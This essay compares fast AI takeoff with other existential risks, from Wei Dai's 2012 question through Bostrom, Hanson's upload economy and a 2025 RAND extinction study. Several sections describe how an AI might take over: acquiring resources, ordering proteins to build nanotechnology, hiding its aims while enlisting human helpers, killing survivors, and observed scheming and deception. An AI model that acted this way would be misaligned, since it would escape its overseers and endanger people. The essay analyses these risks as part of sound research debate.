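# Why fast AI takeoff dominates discussion of existential risk, compared with pandemics, nanotechnology, uploads and war

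## The question asked in 2012 and the ideas it needs

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered diseases and several technologies that do not exist yet. Since the early 2000s, a small community of philosophers, computer scientists and amateurs has tried to work out which of these dangers deserves most attention, and much of it settled on artificial intelligence. They most feared a fast takeoff, or "foom", in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human control within days to months, too quickly for society to respond. They thought this would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better.

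In April 2012 the computer engineer Wei Dai (2012), in *against “AI risk”*, asked why fast AI takeoff got so much more concern than other scenarios. He put the question to two overlapping groups. One was LessWrong, the online forum where he posted it, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded a few years earlier to discuss rational thinking. The other was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small charity where Yudkowsky was a research fellow. Its stated aims were to ensure the development of "friendly" AI for everyone's benefit, to prevent unsafe AI from causing harm, and to encourage rational thought about humanity's future. One commenter put its 2010 budget at about $500,000.

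Dai listed five scenarios that seemed to worry these people much less:

- A biological or nanotechnological disaster. Molecular nanotechnology is hypothetical manufacturing that places atoms precisely, possibly with machines that can copy themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, pictured robots the size of bacteria that feed on dirt or other organic matter and could eat up the biosphere.
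- A Malthusian world of uploads. An upload (also "whole brain emulation", or "em") is a computer program that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. Programs are easy to copy, so uploads might multiply until each earned only enough to pay for staying switched on.
- A highly destructive war.
- Bad "memes" or philosophies that spread among humans, or among the enhanced beings who come after them, and override our values.
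- An upload singleton that settles into a poor form. A singleton is a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, able to prevent any challenge to itself. A world government could be one. Dai had in mind an upload that takes over and then stays stuck, far short of the best superintelligence the universe could support.

Little of this was new, since Bostrom had catalogued the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, an engineered virus and the slow erosion of human values by evolutionary pressure ten years earlier. He had also described how an upload might become a singleton by repeatedly improving its own mind, getting better at it each time, and finishing while everyone else was still at a roughly human level. So the people Dai was addressing had read about the alternatives and mostly gone on talking about AI.

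Dai had two complaints about this. The first concerned "AI Risk and Opportunity", a series of posts on strategy that Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, was writing. Dai objected that starting from that title meant assuming, before any analysis, that both the dangers and the opportunities must involve AI. He doubted that even a thorough analysis could support that assumption with any confidence. His second complaint was that the group sometimes looked like a doomsday cult, and he wrote that it would help to stop concentrating on one particular doomsday. He asked whether there were any cults that thought doom was probably coming but weren't sure how.

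Dai thought AI was unsafe. In the discussion under the post, he gave another reason for disliking the phrase "AI risk": it makes people picture something like a physics accident, so AI researchers can consider their work harmless as long as it has little chance of destroying the Earth right away. He thought the real problem was how to "build or become a superintelligence that shares our values", and that any progress in AI that left less time to solve this problem without helping to solve it was bad.

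Part of the disagreement was about what counts as AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had studied most of the rival risks, replied that brain emulations are AI by standard definitions, which puts much of the list under the heading Dai objected to. Dai answered that few people understand "AI risk" that way. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's chapter in the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* was the only one about AI, and that it mentioned none of the scenarios Shulman was counting as AI risk. Dai seems to have been right about usage. In any case, a wider definition of AI doesn't cover pandemics, nanotechnology or war, so someone still has to show that AI is a bigger or more urgent problem than those.

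*Other Existential Risks* (2010), an earlier LessWrong post, had asked for that. Its author understood the institute to be claiming that work on friendly and unsafe AI was the best way for an organisation with its resources to prevent an existential catastrophe. Such a claim needs a quantitative comparison between the effects of working on AI and of working on something else, and the author knew of none that the institute had published. Yudkowsky expected AI far more intelligent than humans within "one to ten decades", probably towards the lower end, and the author conceded that if he was right, the priority followed. But the author saw no detailed case for the date, and preferred to gather information about all existential risks before choosing one to focus on. In February 2014 the author added a note at the top saying that the institute had "evolved substantially" and that the criticisms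 no longer applied to it, but the note does not supply the missing comparison.

### Killing 99% and killing everyone

Comparing these risks requires a measure of how bad each outcome would be, and people disagree about that even when AI is not involved. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. A common threshold is 10% of people within five years, though Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reserves the term for events that kill at least 5 billion. An existential catastrophe has to be permanent. If humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia, the disaster was not existential, however many people died.

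Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. In a world of 8 billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people, and the second also kills the remaining 80 million. Counting only deaths, the step from peace to the first war is ninety-nine times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. Parfit thought the second step was much worse, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.

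Bostrom's cautious estimate of the number of future lives that extinction would prevent excludes space colonies and minds running on computers. It assumes that the Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and that a life lasts about a century. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million times the number of people alive today. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million.

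The arithmetic depends on premises that Bostrom sets out: lives usually have positive value, the value adds up across people, and it does not depend on when someone lives or on whether that person already exists. Many people would object to the last of these. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, defends the view that, other things equal, extinction makes the world neither better nor worse. She accepts that a person can lose something by never coming into existence. But on the principle she defends, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some point in that outcome. The 10¹⁶ people whom Parfit's second war prevents never exist in the outcome where it happens, so their missing lives do not count against it. The 80 million additional deaths do count and are terrible, but they are about one per cent of the deaths the first war had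 already caused.

Roberts discusses a case, devised by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which humanity goes extinct without anyone being killed. Everyone takes a pill that makes their own life as good as possible but leaves them infertile. If taking the pill makes the world worse, it must be because of people who will never be born. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Roberts is answering, thinks it does make the world worse, and he regards extinction as the worst outcome that could practically happen. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement.

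Most people who work on existential risk side with Parfit, unlike most of the public. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked British volunteers about a version in which the lesser catastrophe kills 80%, so that recovery would be more plausible. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, 23% judged the step from 80% to everyone to be the greater one. Among people who had named existential risk as their most important cause, 24 out of 28 gave that answer. This second group is tiny and was recruited through a newsletter and social media groups for people who were already committed, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance. Part of the gap may come from how much attention people pay to the long term. When the instructions reminded British volunteers to think about long-term consequences, the share rose to 50%, and when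 survival led to a utopia it reached 77%.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the public doesn't dismiss the danger either. The median American respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent at 15%. Respondents also said how high the chance would have to be before preventing extinction became society's highest priority, and the median answers were 30% in the US and 40% in China. For anyone who accepts Bostrom's premises, a 5% chance is already far more than enough to make it the highest priority.

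All this can change the order of Dai's list. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential at about 1 in 1,000, which is fifty times lower. Someone who cares mainly about that long-term potential will therefore rank war lower than someone who cares mainly about the people now living. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations do not matter at all, because billions of living people might die.

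The upload and value scenarios are harder to classify because they need not begin with anyone's death. Bostrom considers a future comparable in seriousness to extinction if it reaches advanced technology in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it well but is later ruined. Under Roberts' principle, the poor uploads in the Malthusian scenario would count, because they exist and could have been better off, but the flourishing beings that a stagnant singleton never creates would not. Those who accept the broad definition must still decide how large a loss is "drastic" and what to measure it against. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the rival definitions and finds that the concept is not completely clear. Dai's fifth scenario, a world that is merely much worse than the best possible one, depends on that definition more than any other scenario on his list.

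### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Suppose everyone agreed on how bad and how likely each disaster was. They still wouldn't know where to send the next dollar. People who compare causes in this way usually weigh scale, meaning how much harm the problem threatens once its probability is taken into account, neglectedness, meaning how little money and work it already receives relative to its size, and tractability, meaning how much of the problem a given increase in effort would remove. The three multiply:

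good done by an extra dollar = size of the problem × share of it removed by each 1% increase in effort × percentage increase in effort that a dollar buys

If two problems are equally large and tractable, but one receives $10 million a year and the other $1 billion, an extra million dollars raises the effort on the first by 10% and on the second by 0.1%. The money therefore does a hundred times as much good on the first. This is why a danger that few people work on can take priority over a better-known one of the same size, or even a larger one. For the same reason, Shulman's reply to Dai depended on how neglected each risk was as well as how large.

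If nothing can be done about a problem, though, the product is zero. *Other Existential Risks* raised this objection against people who favoured AI because it was neglected, warning that problems may get little attention "precisely because people know that there's nothing that can be done about them". In 2010 this might have been true of AI, since nobody knew what a friendly AI would look like or whether research done decades in advance would help. The paper also denied that AI was unusually neglected, because all existential risks seemed to get very little attention.

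### Reasons and causes

Dai could have been asking for a reason to focus on AI or for the cause of that focus, and the replies under his post mixed the two. One commenter argued that a well-made AI could solve the problems of war and nanotechnology for us, so it made sense to work on AI first. This is a reason, and we can test it by asking whether such an AI is achievable in time. Another commenter thought the focus had "something to do with who started the blog", which is a cause. It could be true even if AI were also the greatest danger facing humanity, just as an institute with AI in its name would publish mostly about AI however the risks actually ranked.

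Probabilities, death tolls and the likely effect of more research are evidence about whether the priority is justified, while who founded, joined and left the groups is evidence about how it came about. The history still matters to readers who cannot check the arguments and must rely on the judgement of people who have. A third commenter supposed that people read Yudkowsky on AI and that "those that agree tend to stick around". If so, a broad consensus on the forum was weaker evidence than the same consensus would have been among people whose agreement had not influenced whether they stayed.

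## The case for putting AI first

Shulman had looked into nuclear winter, biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate engineering and robotic weapons by the time he answered Dai. Speaking only for himself, he replied that he saw nothing comparably large and neglected among the scenarios on Dai's list that weren't forms of AI risk. He thought a series meant to explain one neglected subject didn't need to cover every existential risk, as a grand overview could.

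Shulman compared AI and biology by how often a global catastrophe from each would also be an existential one. He thought the existential risk from biology was much smaller than the catastrophic risk, a gap like the one between Ord's figures for nuclear war. He thought the catastrophic and existential risks from AI were close to each other, and both much larger than the existential risk from biology. Shulman said Bill Gates also thought AI was the larger existential risk but preferred to work on biology, because its catastrophic risk was larger in the medium term and easier to reduce.

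In a draft of the chapter Dai had pointed to, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (published by Oxford University Press in 2008), Yudkowsky (2006) gave his reasons for thinking that an AI catastrophe would so often be permanent. Bostrom developed them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, gave the bluntest version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where "it" means AI far more capable than humans, built with anything like present methods. These works contain several arguments, and someone can accept one without accepting the others. For example, they can believe that an AI disaster would be permanent without believing that a small team could prevent it.

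### Why an AI might leave no survivors

Killing the last few thousand people on Earth requires sustained, deliberate effort, because a virus doesn't seek out people who have isolated themselves and a bomb does nothing more once it has exploded. An AI with goals might keep up that effort, even if it didn't hate anyone.

The first premise of this argument is that almost any system that pursues goals will tend to protect itself, resist changes to those goals, and acquire resources. Omohundro argued for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), but allowed for exceptions, such as systems that want to modify their own goals. The second premise is that humans are either a resource or an obstacle. Yudkowsky wrote that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

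Yudkowsky also described how an AI might get the physical means to act. In his scenario, the AI thinks a million times faster than a person, so one week gives it 19,500 years of thinking time. It works out how proteins fold, orders some from laboratories by courier, and uses them to start building molecular nanotechnology. After that, it no longer has to wait for humans. Yudkowsky admitted he had imagined the whole scenario, and he expected a smarter mind to find a better route.

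Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gave two reasons to doubt that an indifferent AI would ignore us as people ignore most insects. First, living things contain usable energy, and even an AI that took its energy from the Sun instead would leave the Earth to freeze. Second, people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Soares thought that getting rid of humans would be easier than watching them forever. He compared us to horses, whose numbers collapsed after the invention of the car. Horses are still around because some people like having them. He thought that making an AI like having humans around, even a little, would be almost as hard as solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend.

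Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He thought the probability that an AI takeover would kill billions of people was nearer 50% than 99%. He guessed that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, and that keeping the Earth livable might slow its expansion by about a month. If sparing us takes so little, even a tiny preference for or against having humans around would decide whether we survive. Christiano considered other causes of mass death more likely than indifference. AI systems at war with each other might be unable to accept a delay of even a few days, and a weak AI might have to carry out threats to get its way.

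Soares answered that he had only been describing an AI that doesn't care at all. He admitted that he hadn't thought much about the alternatives, because a few humans surviving on a spare asteroid mattered little to him next to losing the rest of the universe. Another commenter's extremely rough estimate was that a misaligned AI that took over would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance of killing everyone. That implies a one-in-three chance of extinction after such a takeover, though the commenter later revised the estimate down.

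The claim that everyone dies is therefore much less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares's title suggests. One participant objected that this matters, because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. But a takeover could be permanent even if it left survivors. People who survive a plague can rebuild without opposition, while people living under an AI that controls the planet can rebuild only if it lets them. I think this is the better version of the finality argument, and it doesn't require the AI to hunt down survivors.

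*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. For the report, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. The scientist, Vermeer (2025), explained the results for readers of Scientific American in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

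The team did not think an AI could cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few to irradiate all usable farmland. Pathogens came closer, but one that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality, but the AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

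The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though RAND couldn't see what AI in particular would contribute.

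In every scenario, the AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after its human maintainers were dead. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but he didn't rule it out, and he thought someone might accidentally build an AI that met all four conditions. He opposed halting AI development, but recommended fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety.

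The Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objected in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods, and that conquerors rarely need to kill everybody. When the Germans bombed Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, and a country of 9 million surrendered. An AI that gained control this way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. Foreign armies freed the Dutch five years later, but nobody would be left outside to do that if an AI controlled the whole world.

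A commenter complained that the Observatory hadn't offered any concrete strategy that RAND had missed. The complaint is fair, and the Observatory admitted that its loss-of-control scenario was speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) did try to give examples of how AI might lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans, presenting them as possibilities to avoid rather than predictions.

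RAND's results also support putting AI first, though neither side made much of this. All three scenarios need an actor who intends extinction, and the pathogen scenario needs one who goes after survivors once society has collapsed. Ordinary wars and accidents have no such actor. The report is evidence that extinction would be difficult for an AI to cause, and that extinction from the same weapons would be even harder without a persistent agent.

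### Fewer warnings and no second attempt

Shulman next argued that people can learn from small biological disasters. An outbreak that kills thousands may lead governments to prepare for one that could kill billions. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) recalled growing up with dire predictions about the ozone hole, acid rain and overpopulation, then watching people deal with many of these problems, including the ozone hole, which the Montreal Protocol largely fixed. For decades he hoped that unexpected progress would also make worries about AI obsolete, but by 2023 he thought the problem was rapidly getting worse.

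With superintelligence there may be no small disaster to learn from. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Singularity Institute's statement of its purpose by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, began with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 prediction of rapid recursive self-improvement. If that happens, the first AI to escape control may also be the last one humans build. Yudkowsky and Soares made this central to their book, arguing that engineers can test an AI only while it is too weak to kill them, but their methods have to work on one that is strong enough to do so. They compared this to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs.

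The argument holds only if early failures are absent or useless, and they clearly aren't absent. Vermeer noted that developers had already observed AI systems with a capacity for scheming and deception. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by another RAND team (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), treated loss of control as an emergency that governments and developers could prepare for, which only makes sense if somebody survives it and can respond. A more careful version of the argument is that warnings will come but people may learn the wrong lesson from them, because a fix that controls a weak system may not control a strong one. The speed of takeoff determines how much time there would be to find this out.

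Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely course, but he argued for planning for them even if they weren't. If people prepare for a sharp jump and AI develops slowly instead, they can change their plans, and much of the technical work will still be useful. But if they prepare for slow development and get a sharp jump, they may all die before they can change anything. This is probably the most direct answer to Dai's question about why fast takeoff got so much attention.

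The case for focusing on fast takeoff is weaker if fast and slow takeoff require different work. Money spent on getting a single AI right doesn't build the laws and institutions that people would need if AI took over gradually. Slow development could also be fatal. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes a researcher who thinks humanity could lose control and go extinct either quickly, through a rogue AI, or gradually, as he and his colleagues described in the paper "Gradual Disempowerment".

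Yudkowsky also thought the lack of data made AI more worrying. Astronomers can estimate the annual chance of an asteroid strike, and physicists can use well-confirmed theories to put a tiny upper limit on the chance that an experiment destroys the planet. Nobody can do either for AI, so nobody can dismiss the risk by calculation, but this doesn't show that the risk is high. Nielsen, who takes the danger seriously, thought the arguments for and against it were both weak because the problem is intrinsically difficult.

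### One team and the rest of the world

The arguments so far are that AI is unusually dangerous. The leverage argument is that working on it is also unusually useful, partly because success would remove other dangers and partly because a small group might succeed.

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature or the UN, to cooperate. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place. He thought unanimous strategies were usually impossible and majoritarian ones took decades, while raising a hundred million dollars for a local strategy was hard but "vastly easier" than changing global politics. Preventing war or the creation of a dangerous pathogen needs cooperation from nearly everyone who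 could do harm, but building a friendly AI might need only one competent team.

This depends on what he called a first-mover effect. For this effect to hold, the first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, must be able to destroy humanity if it is unfriendly, or to stop any later AI from doing so if it is friendly. His precedent was our own species, which is only slightly different from chimpanzees but reached language and technology a little earlier and ended up with all of the technology.

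Nielsen doubted that one safe superintelligence would protect people. Even if a company built a perfectly safe one, other people would learn to build their own, because AI systems consist mostly of ideas. Some of those people would be careless or have a very different notion of safety. He pointed out that users quickly removed the safeguards from early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In his view, every superintelligence anyone ever builds has to be safe, which seems to require surveillance of everybody.

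Yudkowsky considered a world like this, in which a single AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of friendly ones, and no AI could stop people from building more AIs. He wrote that "in this scenario we are doomed", because people would eventually build a destructive one, just as anyone who keeps dealing cards from a deck will eventually deal the ace of clubs. He thought such a balance of abilities was unlikely. The disagreement is therefore about whether the first aligned superintelligence would be willing and able to police the world. If it were, the leverage argument would work, but the world would also get a singleton, and everyone would have to live with whatever the one team built.

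Governments also make the single-team scenario less plausible. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* argues that powerful militaries are unlikely to leave AI research in private hands indefinitely, and that rivalry between countries could lead to more risk-taking and worse judgement. If a team seemed about to gain permanent control of the world, nuclear-armed states would also have a reason to attack before it succeeded.

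Yudkowsky no longer relies on a single team. His book with Soares calls for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, and the researcher quoted by the Imagining the Digital Future Center also wants an international ban. In the terms of the 2008 chapter, this is at best a majoritarian strategy. If they are right, a few people can't solve the problem alone, and AI has lost one of its advantages as a cause over war and pandemics, which need the same kind of widespread cooperation. AI could still be the most important problem for other reasons.

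### State risks, step risks and which technology comes first

Even if a small team can't solve the problem, an aligned superintelligence could be the best protection against other existential risks. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers what this implies for the order and timing of new technologies.

Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from staying in some condition, and it grows with time. The longer humanity stays on one planet, for instance, the more likely it is to be hit by a large asteroid. A step risk comes from making a transition, and it ends when the transition does. Crossing a minefield twice as fast, for example, doesn't halve the danger. Bostrom thought creating superintelligence might be a step risk if takeoff is fast. The danger would then depend mostly on how well people had prepared, and hardly at all on whether takeoff lasted milliseconds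 or hours.

A superintelligence developed safely could deflect asteroids, stop pandemics and, if it were a singleton, prevent wars and arms races. This is a reason to want AI before molecular nanotechnology, because AI that went well could help humanity survive nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it unaided and then survive AI as well. Yudkowsky had made the same argument, and added that powerful nanotechnological computers would make AI easier to build but no easier to align. He didn't expect defences against nanotechnology to arrive in time by themselves, pointing out that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests.

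He applied similar reasoning to uploads, arguing that scanning a brain and then improving it would take more computing power, and probably better brain science, than building an AI from scratch. He compared improving an upload to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which would be harder than building the 747. So he expected people to have to deal with AI first, even if they would have preferred uploads.

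Bostrom pointed out that the case for developing AI as soon as possible assumes it would be equally risky whenever it arrived. If people can use extra time to make it safer, they have to weigh that benefit against the state risks that build up while they wait.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose all other existential risks add up to 0.1% a year, and a two-year delay would lower the risk from AI by one percentage point. The delay adds 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 points of other risk and removes 1 point of AI risk, so it is worthwhile. More exactly, if the delay lowers AI risk from 10% to 9%, the chance of surviving all these risks rises from 90% to 0.999² × 91%, or about 90.8%.

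Different numbers can reverse the result:

| Other risks per year | Delay | Reduction in AI risk | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 years | 1 point | 0.2 points | Delay |
| 0.5% | 2 years | 1 point | 1 point | About even |
| 1% | 2 years | 1 point | 2 points | Go ahead |
| 0.1% | 2 years | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | Go ahead |
| 0.1% | 20 years | 1 point | about 2 points | Go ahead |

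For comparison, Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war works out to about 0.001% a year. Other risks would have to be hundreds of times larger than this before a useful two-year delay became a mistake. It is less certain that people would use the time well. If a delay mainly let computers get cheaper and more competitors catch up, it could make AI more dangerous, and the delay would then be a mistake even if there were no other risks. A delay could also let nanotechnology or engineered pandemics arrive first, which would raise the annual risk from other sources.

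Whether AI is a state risk depends on how it turns out. If Nielsen is right that every future system has to be safe, then AI is a state risk, and the danger keeps growing for as long as people can build new systems, even if the first superintelligence is safe.

### If success with AI is unlikely

One reply in the 2012 thread was that the leverage argument fails if success with AI is very unlikely. Relying on a friendly superintelligence to prevent war makes little sense if nobody is going to manage to build one.

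Some arithmetic, again only illustrative, shows when this works. If superintelligence is coming anyway, humanity has to survive everything else until it arrives, and then the AI has to turn out well:

chance of a good future = chance of surviving other risks × chance that AI goes well

Suppose we have a 90% chance of surviving the other risks and, if we do, a 50% chance that AI goes well, which makes the overall chance of a good outcome 45%. Reducing the other risks by one percentage point adds 0.5 points to that total, while raising the chance that AI goes well by one point adds 0.9. If AI has only a 2% chance of going well, raising that chance by one point still adds 0.9, but reducing the other risks by one point adds just 0.02, because AI would very likely kill or disempower the people saved from war or plague.

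So a low chance of success with AI doesn't by itself defeat the argument, since it makes work on the other risks less valuable too. The argument also depends on how much the work improves the odds. If the effort that would take a whole point off other risks could raise the chance of success with AI by only a hundredth of a point, then at these odds it would add 0.009 points when spent on AI and 0.02 when spent on the other risks, so the other risks would come first. Work on a nearly hopeless problem often improves the odds this little, which is probably the point of the objection.

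The objection is much stronger if humanity can survive without superintelligence. People who survive a pandemic then don't have to face AI afterwards, so the benefit of reducing pandemic risk isn't discounted by the chance that AI later kills them. Yudkowsky didn't think our species could last for thousands or millions of years without a mind eventually exceeding human intelligence, but a century without one would be long enough to change the priorities.

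Yudkowsky and Soares now think success with current methods is close to hopeless, and they conclude that people should stop building such systems. AI remains the top priority in this view, but a halt would make the other risks more important. If those risks total 0.1% a year, a fifty-year halt would expose humanity to almost 5 percentage points of existential risk without a superintelligence to help, so the people who most distrust AI would also have the most reason to worry about pandemics and war.

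## Competing uploads and drifting values as the greater danger

Two of Dai's scenarios are that uploads multiply until they are all poor, and that bad philosophies spread until they override our values. Both could happen without anyone seizing control, through ordinary decisions about work, reproduction and belief that might each look reasonable to whoever makes them. Part of the worry is value drift, in which the values that steer civilisation gradually change into ones its present members would reject. If this view is right, humanity could lose most of what makes the future worth having even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

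### How copying drives down wages

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains before they learned to build an intelligent machine from scratch. Hanson, now an economist, had spent nine years on AI research and thought designing an intelligence might be one of the hardest tasks people ever faced. Copying one might require only a good model of how small parts of the brain, such as cells and synapses, respond to one another. He compared this to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program.

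In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer who has become an upload. The copy would start without money, a spouse or a job, but would have the same training and could begin work at once. The lawyer might agree if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living, and if the copy could earn more than that, it could also repay a loan for the computer it runs on. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each one adds another contract lawyer to the market, so the wage falls to the lowest amount that any such lawyer will accept.

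Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lawyer earns $60,000 a year and costs $6,000 a year to run. A copy would clear $54,000, so she or a lender has a strong reason to make one. Copying stays worthwhile until the wage is down to $6,000. If the running cost then halves every two years, the wage follows it:

wage after t years = $6,000 × (1/2)^(t/2)

After six years, the cost of running an uploaded lawyer has halved three times, from $6,000 to $750, and the wage is also $750. That still buys the upload as much computing as $6,000 did at the start, but it won't cover a human lawyer's food and housing. The calculation assumes that copying is free and legal, that employers can absorb the extra lawyers, and that at least some good lawyers will work for no more than it costs to run them.

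Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves, a small minority willing to do so would produce the same result, provided it had too many members to agree to keep their wages high. A large share of the world's contract lawyers might then be copies of one person.

This hasn't happened to biological people because a child takes about twenty years to raise and train, and for the last few centuries wealth has grown faster than population. Copies of uploads wouldn't need raising or training, so their number could grow as fast as factories could build computers for them. They would end up in the Malthusian condition on Dai's list, with income per head reduced to the cost of running an upload.

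Hanson later wrote a book about this world, *The Age of Em* (2016). The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that readers could follow it only if they already knew Hanson's thinking in great detail. He still accepted its central mechanism, writing that Malthus's model had been a colossal failure for biological humans for centuries but would finally work once people could copy minds like software.

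The book describes wages near subsistence, so ems could earn slightly more than they need to survive. *The Age of Em* (2016), a review on the blog Bayesian Investor with the same title as the book, describes most ems in the scenario as comfortable. A commenter there, apparently Hanson, guessed that a typical em would earn 10% more than subsistence, or $825 a year in the example above.

Few people today would accept such a life. Hanson thought this reluctance would stop wages from falling all the way if values stayed the same, but he didn't expect them to. Among ordinary humans, selection for different values is slow. The Hutterites, a religious group in the US, averaged nine children per family for a century, and people like them could in principle come to dominate the population, but only after many generations. An upload passes its values to a copy almost exactly and at once. Uploads who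 valued life even when it was hard would make the most copies, and lenders would seek them out because they would be the most likely to repay.

In the long run, Hanson expected the successful uploads to be those who earned the best return on their investments, including investments in copies of themselves. They would give up any comfort that didn't make them more productive, but they wouldn't be as poor as possible, because uploads that copied themselves recklessly would lose out too. Many would regard the death of a recent copy as no worse than getting too drunk to remember a party. They would also have little reason to raise children, since an adult copy would be cheaper and could start work immediately.

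### Why Hanson doesn't consider it a disaster

Hanson thought almost everyone could gain from this. Wages per head would fall, but the much larger number of workers would raise total wealth, and humans could live on their share of it. How a person fared would depend heavily on what they owned. Suppose two people each earn $60,000, and one also gets $20,000 a year from shares. Uploads then push the wage down to $750 and raise the income from shares fivefold. The shareholder's income rises from $80,000 to $100,750, while the other person's falls to $750.

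Hanson advised people to own a mixture of assets before uploads arrived. If voters demanded help for those who hadn't, he preferred taxing uploads to banning them. He pointed out that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He also admitted that political systems often fail to find deals that leave everyone better off. His optimism therefore depends on institutions that don't exist yet, and someone with no shares has good reason to doubt that they ever will.

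He opposed delaying uploads because computers would keep improving in the meantime, making the first uploads faster and cheaper to copy. That would make the change more sudden and give the first few people to upload a bigger advantage over everyone else. To keep the peace, he wanted uploads to live, work and trade with ordinary people, since slaves and other segregated groups are more likely to rebel. He did see dangers for the uploads themselves, since a thief who stole one copy could make millions more and torture them into working.

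As for their poverty, Hanson thought that someone who makes many poor copies of herself, when she could have remained one rich person, has shown that she prefers having the copies. Parents make a similar choice when they spend money on children. Each copy remembers choosing to make copies, although it didn't exist at the time. In the book, he also tried to reassure readers by pointing out that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few hundred years ago, have lived near subsistence. Caplan thought reassurances like this consistently backfired.

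Caplan's more serious objection was about who would be copied most. Hanson predicted how ems would behave from how humans behave, but the ems would be copied from only a tiny, carefully chosen group of humans. Caplan asked on Econlib why employers wouldn't choose the most robot-like people, workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. If they did, most of the book's details would be roughly the opposite of what would happen, and a world of ems would look much more like a world of AI than Hanson allowed.

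The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepted nearly everything Hanson had predicted about an em economy, but expected companies to keep removing whatever distracted ems from work, beginning with most of their interest in sex. They would end up as "cogs" with no thoughts except about the task in front of them, and he wasn't sure what it would mean for them to be conscious. Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, replied that Alexander himself had a demanding full-time job and still found time to write long, careful essays, which made him the kind of person an em economy would copy. Hanson argued that breaks make workers more productive, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that love and sex help people form useful relationships. These traits persisted because they helped our ancestors compete, he said, so it would often make more sense to repurpose them than to remove them.

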